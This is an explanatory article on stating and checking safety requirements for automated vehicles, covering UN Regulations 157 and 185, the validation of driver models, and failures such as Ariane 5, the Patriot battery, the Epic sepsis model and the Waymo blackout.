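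VNN-COMP's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists the 2026 event for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon. A separate competition covers networks that control a moving system, so a tool has to track the network and the system's movement together over time. Four tools attempted 12 such problems in 2026.

### Guarantees that are empty

A statement of the form "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false. So if no situation can satisfy the assumptions A, the proof succeeds for any guarantee G.

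Suppose the pedestrian requirement assumes a speed of at most 30 km/h, and someone responsible for traffic flow adds an assumption that the vehicle always travels at 35 km/h or more. No vehicle can satisfy both assumptions, so a theorem prover would accept the claim that the vehicle stops within 15 metres, and also the claim that it stops within one metre. The conflict is obvious here, but one like it could be hard to notice among several hundred assumptions written by different teams.

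Engineers can check whether the assumptions contradict each other by using the program to search for a situation in which they all hold. Any situation it finds should also be one that could happen on a road. Engineers can also replace the guarantee with something absurd, such as stopping within one metre, and see whether the program still reports a proof.

Assumptions can also be consistent but so restrictive that the guarantee rarely applies. On a street lined with parked vans, perhaps only 300 of every 1,000 pedestrians who step into the road are visible from 15 metres away. The proof covers those 300, so the developer needs another argument for the other 700. A safety case should therefore report how often the assumptions hold where the vehicle will drive.

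A guarantee applies more often if its assumptions cover more situations, but the vehicle may then have to drive more cautiously. For example, with parked vans on both sides, the vehicle has to slow to about 22 km/h for the guarantee to cover people who appear eight metres away.

### Assumptions that turn out to be false

A proof remains valid when one of its assumptions is false, but it no longer guarantees safety. In the RSS example, the rear car's gap of 43.2 metres is calculated on the assumption that the front car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car brakes only at its assumed minimum rate, the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the rear car cannot determine exactly how hard the front car can brake.

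Developers can reduce the danger by calculating how wrong each assumption can be before the guarantee fails. At 30 km/h, with 15 metres to stop, the deceleration can fall from 4 to about 3.2 m/s² if the reaction time stays at 0.5 seconds, or the reaction time can rise to about 0.75 seconds if the deceleration stays at 4 m/s². Engineers can use these margins to decide which conditions the vehicle needs to monitor, but the vehicle also needs a way to detect a false assumption while driving.

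### Nobody has defined a pedestrian in pixels

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because the networks' inputs have a physical meaning, such as a distance in feet. A camera supplies only brightness and colour values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian. An engineer therefore cannot state, in a form a verifier could check, that a detector recognises every pedestrian in clear view.

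Many of the competition's image problems need no such formula because they start with a picture that a person has already labelled. The task is to prove that the network gives the same answer, assuming that no pixel changes by more than a small amount. One benchmark does this for object detection, where the network has to keep finding the same object. These proofs are useful against slight noise, but a pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by a large amount, so the proofs don't cover the resulting image.

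Another benchmark in the competition defines changes physically, as tiny camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. One tool settled all 100 of these problems, proving the property in 97, but a vehicle's camera moves much more than the benchmark allows whenever the vehicle goes over a bump.

A more ambitious approach uses a second neural network to generate the images. In one benchmark, five numbers determine a picture of a vehicle on the road ahead, and one of them sets its distance. The tools check whether another network estimates that distance correctly for every picture that a small range of the five numbers can produce. Three tools settled all 21 problems. An engineer could do the same for pedestrians, but would have to assume that the generated pictures show every way a real pedestrian can look, because the proof would not cover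 a child in fog, for example, if the generator never produces one.

For the pedestrian requirement, developers can therefore prove that the vehicle will stop if the detector reports the person in time, but they have to estimate from tests how often the detector does so. If it reports 9,999 out of every 10,000 pedestrians in time, the proof applies to those 9,999. The claim about the whole vehicle is then a failure rate, which depends on the mix of pedestrians, light and weather in the tests.

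## How a UN regulation made "foreseeable and preventable" testable

A stopping calculation much like the one for the pedestrian requirement already appears in UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake a car in motorway traffic while the driver stays available to take over.

The regulation also contains a requirement that is almost as open as "all foreseeable situations". Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which includes the 01 series of amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), has the same wording.

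The regulation limits the operating context. The original text limited the system to 60 km/h, and the 01 series allows up to 130 km/h. Both versions confine it to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. For a few dangerous events within that context, the regulation specifies when the system has to avoid a collision.

### The cut-in clause

A cut-in happens when a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the automated car. By naming the manoeuvre, the regulation removes any argument about whether a manufacturer should have foreseen it. The clause then separates the cut-ins that the system must survive from the rest, using three conditions:

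- The other car is slower than the automated car and keeps its forward speed.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it reaches a reference line.
- When it reaches that line, the time to collision is greater than v_rel/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The reference line lies 0.3 metres inside the automated car's lane. The other car reaches the line when the outside of its nearest front tyre does. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the cars would touch if neither changed speed, and v_rel is the speed at which the gap closes.

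The formula comes from the stopping distance used earlier, d = vρ + v²/(2b). The automated car doesn't need to stop here, only to slow to the other car's speed, so the closing speed takes the place of v. With a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the gap it needs is:

d = 0.35 v_rel + v_rel²/(2 · 6)

Dividing by v_rel turns this distance into a time and gives the expression in the clause. The clause doesn't label the two constants, but *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) also treats them as a reaction time and a deceleration.

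Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the other car at 20 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres.

| Closing speed | Time to collision must exceed | Gap at the reference line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

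A tester can stage this with two cars and a painted line. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the system fails if the cars collide when the gap is 13 metres, but the clause does not require it to avoid a collision when the gap is 10 metres. Two assessors with the same measurements should agree on the result, which they could not do with "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" alone.

The threshold is a minimum. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² after the same delay needs only 9.8 metres, so it could avoid the collision at 10 metres. The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another one. That duty still applies below the threshold, but an assessor then has to work out what the particular car could have done.

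### What the conditions leave out

The condition on forward speed excludes cutting in and then braking, a common kind of bad driving. Suppose the other car enters with a gap of 12 metres, just above the threshold, and immediately brakes at 3 m/s². An automated car that reacts after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² would hit it at a relative speed of about 31 km/h. Under the clause, this collision would not count as a failure.

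The 0.72-second minimum excludes sudden swerves. A car whose tyre starts 0.6 metres outside the lane has to move 0.9 metres sideways to reach the reference line. At 1 m/s this takes 0.9 seconds, so the clause applies, but at 2 m/s it takes 0.45 seconds, so the clause doesn't apply however large the gap is. The clause also doesn't specify who or what the movement must be visible to, so it needs the same independent definition of visibility as the pedestrian requirement.

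The clause doesn't mention the road surface either. On ice, a car might decelerate at only 1.5 m/s². If it began to react at the reference line, it would need 3.7 seconds at a closing speed of 10 m/s, three times the threshold. The regulation deals with this by requiring the system to adapt its speed to the weather and allowing drivers to activate it only when environmental conditions permit. The formula therefore depends on an environment assumption about grip that appears in a different part of the document.

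### A pedestrian on the motorway

The regulation includes a pedestrian clause, even though the system may operate only on roads where pedestrians are not allowed. The drafters evidently expected people to walk there anyway, a possibility that Uber's engineers missed in Tempe.

This clause covers an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h and whom the car would hit within 0.2 metres of its centre line. The system must avoid the collision at speeds up to 60 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 60 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop. At constant speed it would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds, while a pedestrian at 5 km/h walks 2.6 metres. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the car has to start reacting while the pedestrian is still nearly a metre outside the lane.

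The original text required the system to avoid this collision up to its maximum operational speed. That speed could not exceed 60 km/h at the time, so the clause covered the whole operating context. When the 01 series raised the limit to 130 km/h, the pedestrian clause still required avoidance only up to 60 km/h. Above that, the system only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". This is understandable, since the same car needs about 127 metres to stop from 130 km/h. But the requirement is now weaker in the added part of the operating context, and a reader who checks only that the regulation still has a pedestrian clause would miss the change.

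The regulation acknowledges that the system might not fully meet its collision-avoidance requirements outside the described conditions, but even there the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

### The careful driver in the computer

In conditions that the specific clauses don't describe, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation's definitions don't include this term, but an annex provides two mathematical models of such a driver. The models cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car in front, and cut-outs, in which the car in front changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle.

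An assessor can run a model through a simulated scenario. If the model avoids a crash, the collision counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too; otherwise, it counts as unpreventable. Under the original regulation, manufacturers had to demonstrate their systems' performance "by taking guidance from" an appendix on such scenarios, but under the 01 series they "may" take the models as guidance.

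*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how both models handle a cut-in. The first, called the competent and careful driver model, ignores another car until that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and it brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

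The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It predicts the paths of both cars and checks whether they could conflict sideways and lengthways. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for driving that is not defensive enough and one for an imminent crash. "Fuzzy" means that the model uses degrees of danger instead of a single line between safe and unsafe. While the crash score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the other score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces braking at 2 m/s². Once the crash score is above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

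### Comparing the models with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues examined whether either model behaves like a competent and careful person when a crash is close. They used recordings from a large American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. A search for dangerous cut-ins returned 685 events, of which only three were crashes. Researchers on an earlier project had reviewed 209 of these and kept 51, leaving out events with distracted drivers, slow traffic or drivers who steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13 because the video was poor or it was unclear when braking began, which left 38 near-crashes.

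For each event, they reconstructed the movements of both cars and removed the human driver's reaction, so the car continued at constant speed. Then they let each model control the braking. They also ran every event with no reaction, which produced 24 crashes. In the other 14 events, the cars would have missed each other anyway.

| | Human drivers | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
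|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking reaction | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The first model braked in 34 events, and in 27 of them it was later than the human. All three of its crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. This is because the model's delays are fixed, whereas people react faster when a situation looks urgent. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane at 0.5 m/s, its side is only 0.1 metres into the next lane when the model begins to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is already 1.25 metres in.

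The Fuzzy Safety Model had the opposite fault of braking too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that a competent driver would not brake for every small sideways movement.

If a slow model crashes where a careful person would not, the regulation's method classifies a preventable crash as unpreventable, and an unsafe system may pass. An oversensitive model can make the test stricter than any human could meet. It might slow down for a slight drift and so avoid the same car when it swerves two seconds later, whereas a good driver would have ignored the drift and been hit. An oversensitive model is less worrying for public safety, although needless braking on a motorway is also dangerous.

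The two models also give conflicting results. The competent and careful driver model crashed in three events in which the Fuzzy Safety Model did not, so whether those collisions count as preventable depends on which model is used. The regulation allows manufacturers to take guidance from either.

Three crashes in 38 events is far more than bad luck would be expected to produce. The researchers selected events that humans had got through without crashing, so even a perfect copy of an average driver might crash in a few of them. But crashes made up less than 0.5% of the 685 events, a rate that would produce about 0.2 crashes in 38 events, and three is far above that even allowing for the final 38 being more dangerous than average. The volunteers were also unlikely to be especially good drivers. In the sample, 66% were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the drivers were probably average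 or worse, which makes it harder to excuse a "competent and careful" model that reacts later than they did. The sample is small and American, though, and doesn't include cut-outs or drivers who swerved.

### How the description of a scenario changes the answer

Even a perfect driver model has to be run on a scenario. Regulation 157's method describes a cut-in by a few numbers, such as the two cars' speeds and the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and assumes the speeds stay constant. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested how much this simplification affects which collisions count as preventable.

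The researchers started with drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways and selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of a leading car braking. They simulated each one twice, once with the recorded movements and once with a simplified version. Because the recordings contained no near-collisions, they made the scenarios more dangerous by reducing the time gap between the cars from 2 to 0.2 seconds in ten steps. The simulated drivers were the regulation's two models, a third based on the cut-in formula, and a fourth that followed the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. The researchers then compared whether the cars collided, whether the time to collision fell below one second, and whether avoiding a crash would have taken nearly all the available braking.

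A good simplification should fail in the same cases as the recording. Suppose the recorded movements lead to 100 crashes, and the simplified ones reproduce 80 of them but add 40 that don't happen with the recording. The simplification then misses a fifth of the original crashes, and a third of the crashes it produces are false.

de Gelder and Op den Camp found that the choice of simplification had a significant effect, which varied with the type of scenario, the driver model and the criterion. Some of their alternatives matched the recordings better than the regulation's description did. One of the alternatives they tried allows the car cutting in to speed up or slow down. The earlier example shows why this can matter: at a gap of 12 metres, a collision is preventable if the other car holds its speed, but not if it brakes at 3 m/s² and the automated car brakes at 6.

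### Putting a number on "reasonably foreseeable"

Both the formula and the driver models deal mainly with "preventable". Naming cut-ins as a scenario makes them foreseeable in general but doesn't settle how extreme a cut-in the manufacturer has to consider.

Analysts can use traffic recordings to set that limit. They describe each cut-in by its gap, closing speed and sideways speed, estimate how often each combination occurs, and treat every combination above a chosen frequency as reasonably foreseeable. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that ranges of such values can help set the bounds of reasonably foreseeable scenarios. This is an improvement because people can then argue about the data and the cut-off rather than about what someone could have imagined.

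However, the data are too limited to show how often very rare cut-ins occur. The German recordings contained 2,992 cut-ins before the researchers selected the tighter ones. By the rule from the earlier section on testing, if none was of a particular dangerous kind, an analyst can claim with 95% confidence only that this kind makes up less than about one cut-in in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million recorded cut-ins, again with none of that kind. To estimate the frequency of cut-ins rarer than those observed, analysts have to extrapolate from a fitted curve, and different curves can give very different answers.

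Regulators also have to choose the cut-off. Suppose a car meets a cut-in every 10 kilometres, and one in a million of these is exceptionally tight. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year would meet about 100 exceptionally tight cut-ins a year. Traffic data can supply the frequency, but regulators have to decide whether 100 cases a year are too few to count as foreseeable.

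### Regulation 185 and the move to safety cases

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which apply to automated driving in general. The two have largely the same technical content but belong to different treaties.

Their legal status differs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, governments established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union and the United States, and three abstained. Countries still have to turn it into national rules before manufacturers must follow it.

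Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft and gave the parties to the treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. For Regulation 185, this is later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) indicated in June, when it reported that the rules would probably take effect within about a month.

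The new texts take a different approach to evidence. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric".

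Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's requirements on coverage. Manufacturers must explain how they chose scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and document the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used. Assessors then check whether the results from simulation, test tracks and public roads together are enough to support the safety case. Foretellix's conclusion that miles driven are not evidence seems too strong, since driving on public roads is one of the three kinds of testing. The company sells software for testing automated vehicles and has a commercial interest in coverage software.

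The regulator specified most of the operating context in Regulation 157, whereas under Regulation 185 the manufacturer describes its own operating context and the assessor examines the evidence against that description.

The quoted requirements give no figure for "reasonable coverage", so an assessor must still judge whether a manufacturer's chosen measure and target are good enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also returns to the old wording, as it expects regulators to audit whether a manufacturer's analysis covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions".

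A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful human driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a driver model, rules about good behaviour or some combination, and the guidance would not rank these approaches. This avoids writing a faulty driver model into law, but it also lets each manufacturer propose its own definition of a careful driver.

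Even the definition of other road users is still unsettled. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some experts questioned whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to continue the discussion in July.

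### Thresholds and safety cases compared

The case for fixed thresholds is that every manufacturer faces the same test and can know in advance whether it will pass. Outsiders can also check the test itself. Because the regulation publishes the numbers behind a driver model, Olleja and colleagues could show that the model reacts too slowly. If a manufacturer had used the same model in a confidential safety case, only its own staff and the assessor could have noticed the problem.

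But thresholds work best where a few measurements determine the outcome. That is nearly true of two cars in adjacent lanes of a motorway, but not of a city street with cyclists, delivery vans and children. A regulator who tried to write a clause for each case on that street would face the same endless list as the engineers. Engineers may also design only to meet the clause, and a system tuned for cars that hold their speed may do badly when one brakes. A badly chosen threshold also affects every manufacturer at once and remains until governments agree to amend it.

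A safety case can focus on the conditions that cause trouble for a particular vehicle's sensors, and the assessor can ask about hazards that no regulation mentions. This depends on the assessor having enough time and expertise to question a long argument written by people who know the system far better. Approval authorities vary in both, so a manufacturer might get a different decision in another country.

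Regulators can use both approaches. Regulation 157 already combines its clauses with an audit of the manufacturer's safety approach, and a safety case under Regulation 185 could include the cut-in formula as a minimum. China's representative told the forum that her country's rules would build on the global text with "additional and more detailed provisions". Fixed thresholds seem worth keeping for common manoeuvres with simple physics, provided someone tests the numbers against real crashes and near-crashes before they become law. For everything else, regulators could require manufacturers to publish their coverage measures and targets so outsiders can criticise those too.

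## One requirement, two contexts: four cases

When the UN raised the speed limit for automated lane keeping, it did not extend the duty to avoid pedestrians to the higher speeds. But people often move a system into a new context without revising its safety requirements. Investigators and researchers have documented the results for a rocket, a missile defence battery, a hospital alarm and a fleet of driverless taxis.

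### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about half a minute, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. The unit had to measure the rocket's orientation and movement throughout the flight and send the results to the main computer.

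The fault was in a function that the flight did not need. The function aligns the unit before launch and gives meaningful results only while the rocket is standing still, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let launch crews resume a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and no use for it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

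The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as quickly as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert.

A rough calculation shows why the same code was safe on Ariane 4. If the value grows steadily and in proportion to velocity, Ariane 4 would take about 150 seconds to reach the limit. The function stops after 40 seconds, when the value would be about 27% of the limit. Real trajectories are less regular, but the board found that Ariane 4 could not reach the limit and had an adequate margin.

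The unit's specification required it to shut down after any such error, because its designers had thought mainly about random hardware faults, after which a backup can take over. The backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it up.

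The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, even beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. Engineers simulated complete flights, but with other software in place of the unit. They had planned to include the real unit but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered it already fully qualified. After the crash, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

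One line in the unit's specification would have exposed the difference:

> The unit shall work at every horizontal velocity that occurs in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 5 flight.

Testers could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals on the ground, and the board concluded that this would have revealed the problem. The unit's documents should also have stated the largest value its software could convert, so that somebody could compare that limit with the values expected in flight. The board wanted such a statement to be mandatory for every mission-critical device and recommended adding trajectory data to specifications and test requirements. The European Space Agency (ESA) accepted all the recommendations and promised to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996).

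The decision to stop the processor also contributed to the failure. The board wrote that this decision "finally proved fatal" and suggested that the unit could have kept sending its best estimates instead. A more tolerant response to errors might have saved the flight even with the trajectory missing from the specification.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) examined the battery's software and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

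The battery was supposed to track and intercept the missiles it detected. Its designers had expected it to be used in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 mph, and to be moved often, so it would run for only a few hours at each location. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept its Patriots in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 mph. On the day of the attack, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

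After detecting a target, a Patriot calculates a "range gate", the region of sky in which to look for it next. The calculation uses the target's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had only 24 bits to convert the count into a form it could use. This produced an error of just under one ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second.

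| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target is outside the range gate and the system no longer tracks it. GAO's distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, faster than 3,750 mph. At 3,750 mph, the range gate would still shift by about 575 metres after 100 hours, far too much for the system to track the target.

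The same error hardly mattered in the original context. After four hours, it would have shifted the range gate for an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph by about 9 metres. The battery at Dhahran had run 25 times as long and its target was 2.5 times as fast, so the shift was more than 60 times as large.

The Army had some warning, because on 11 February the office responsible for Patriot software received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials thought this was unusual and assumed that other users didn't run their systems for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but did not use the data to work out when the old version would stop tracking. At 2.5% an hour, the shift reaches 50%, where tracking fails, after 20 hours.

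On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The message had the same weakness as "all foreseeable situations", because a crew whose system had been running for 30 hours could not tell whether the warning applied. Crews needed a specific instruction, such as "restart the system at least every four hours", or any other interval well below 20 hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

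### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. It accounts for nearly a million hospital admissions a year in the United States and kills between 12.5% and 15% of these patients in hospital, according to *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021). Doctors can treat sepsis sooner if they recognise it early. Epic, an electronic health records company, therefore added a model to its software to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

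In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

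Wong and colleagues measured an area under the curve of 0.63, which they called substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. This means that if we picked one stay with sepsis and one without at random, the model would give the stay with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time. A perfect model would always do so, and a coin toss would do so half the time. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so the model missed between 1,700 and 1,900 cases.

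Epic disputed the study, partly over what the model had to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He said that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes alone, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

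Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis. A model raises the alarm for 35 of them before the illness begins, and for another 40 only after doctors have started treatment. An evaluator who counts alarms raised at any time during a stay with sepsis would credit the model with finding 75 patients, while one who counts only early alarms would credit it with 35. A hospital that wants early warning should expect the second result.

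Epic's requirement therefore needed a line such as this:

> Sepsis begins when a patient first meets the hospital's clinical definition, and only scores calculated before that time count.

This line would have shown that the definitions differed, but no one could have predicted 0.63 from it. Michigan's patients or treatment practices may also have differed from those in Epic's data. Comparing two accuracy figures doesn't separate these causes, so the mechanism is much less certain than in the Ariane and Patriot cases. The results also apply only to the model as Michigan used it in 2018 and 2019, and a hospital considering a later version would need new results from its own patients.

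### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a vehicle may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages.

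The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at these signals during the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some vehicles waited at junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

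Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that count as needing outside help under the commission's definition. More than 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the vehicle. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to have confused stops with vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total doesn't show how many vehicles were waiting at dark signals.

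A rule that works at every junction can still fail across a city. Suppose remote assistants can answer 60 requests a minute. If the fleet sends 50 a minute, each vehicle gets a quick reply. If it sends 70, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front.

These figures are invented. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but the company would not disclose how many it had for each vehicle on the road. The example still shows why testing one vehicle at one dark signal, even thousands of times, would not reveal the problem, since an assistant is free to answer in each test.

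The delays affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

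The city and Waymo differ on when the trouble began. The head of emergency management told the hearing that it started almost immediately. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes, found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. The vehicle may have stopped for a reason unrelated to dark signals, but then the queue does not explain all of the disruption. The city also admits that it cannot easily separate the vehicles' effects from those of the power cut, and believes that its busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

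The missing line concerns the fleet:

> Signals may be dark across a third of the city at once, with 800 vehicles in the area.

Engineers could simulate this load and measure how long vehicles wait for a reply. A developer might easily leave the line out, because an operational design domain normally describes one vehicle's surroundings. ISO 34503's headings for roads, weather and other road users have no obvious place for the number of vehicles that need help at the same time.

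Waymo has since changed the system so that it can mark a region as having a blackout, which reduces the number of confirmations vehicles there need. A sudden rise in requests now also sets off an internal alert. In a widespread outage, vehicles at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes the human check in the situation Waymo introduced it for. Waymo therefore now needs stronger evidence that the vehicles can handle dark signals safely on their own.

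### Whether anyone could have written the lines beforehand

The missing line is easy to write after an accident, when everyone knows which condition mattered. Before the launch of Ariane 5, engineers would have had to pick out horizontal velocity from a huge number of quantities. The inquiry board was somewhat sympathetic, noting that reviewers on such a programme successfully deal with thousands of potential failures and that errors of this type are not easy to detect.

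But the Ariane engineers had already done most of the search. They had checked every operation that could cause an error of this kind and found seven variables at risk, including the horizontal bias. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. The engineers therefore needed to compare only three variables with a trajectory the project already had.

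The Army needed even less foresight, because for two weeks it had a measurement from which it could calculate the 20-hour limit in one step. Officials may have seen little need for a limit because corrected software was on its way, but a crew could have followed one immediately.

People at Waymo knew about the conditions but perhaps not about their combined effect. San Francisco's agencies say that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are not edge cases, since everyone knows they will happen. There was an earlier sign of trouble on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. In an earlier filing against Waymo's expansion, the City of San Francisco had argued that incidents would increase at least in proportion to the fleet.

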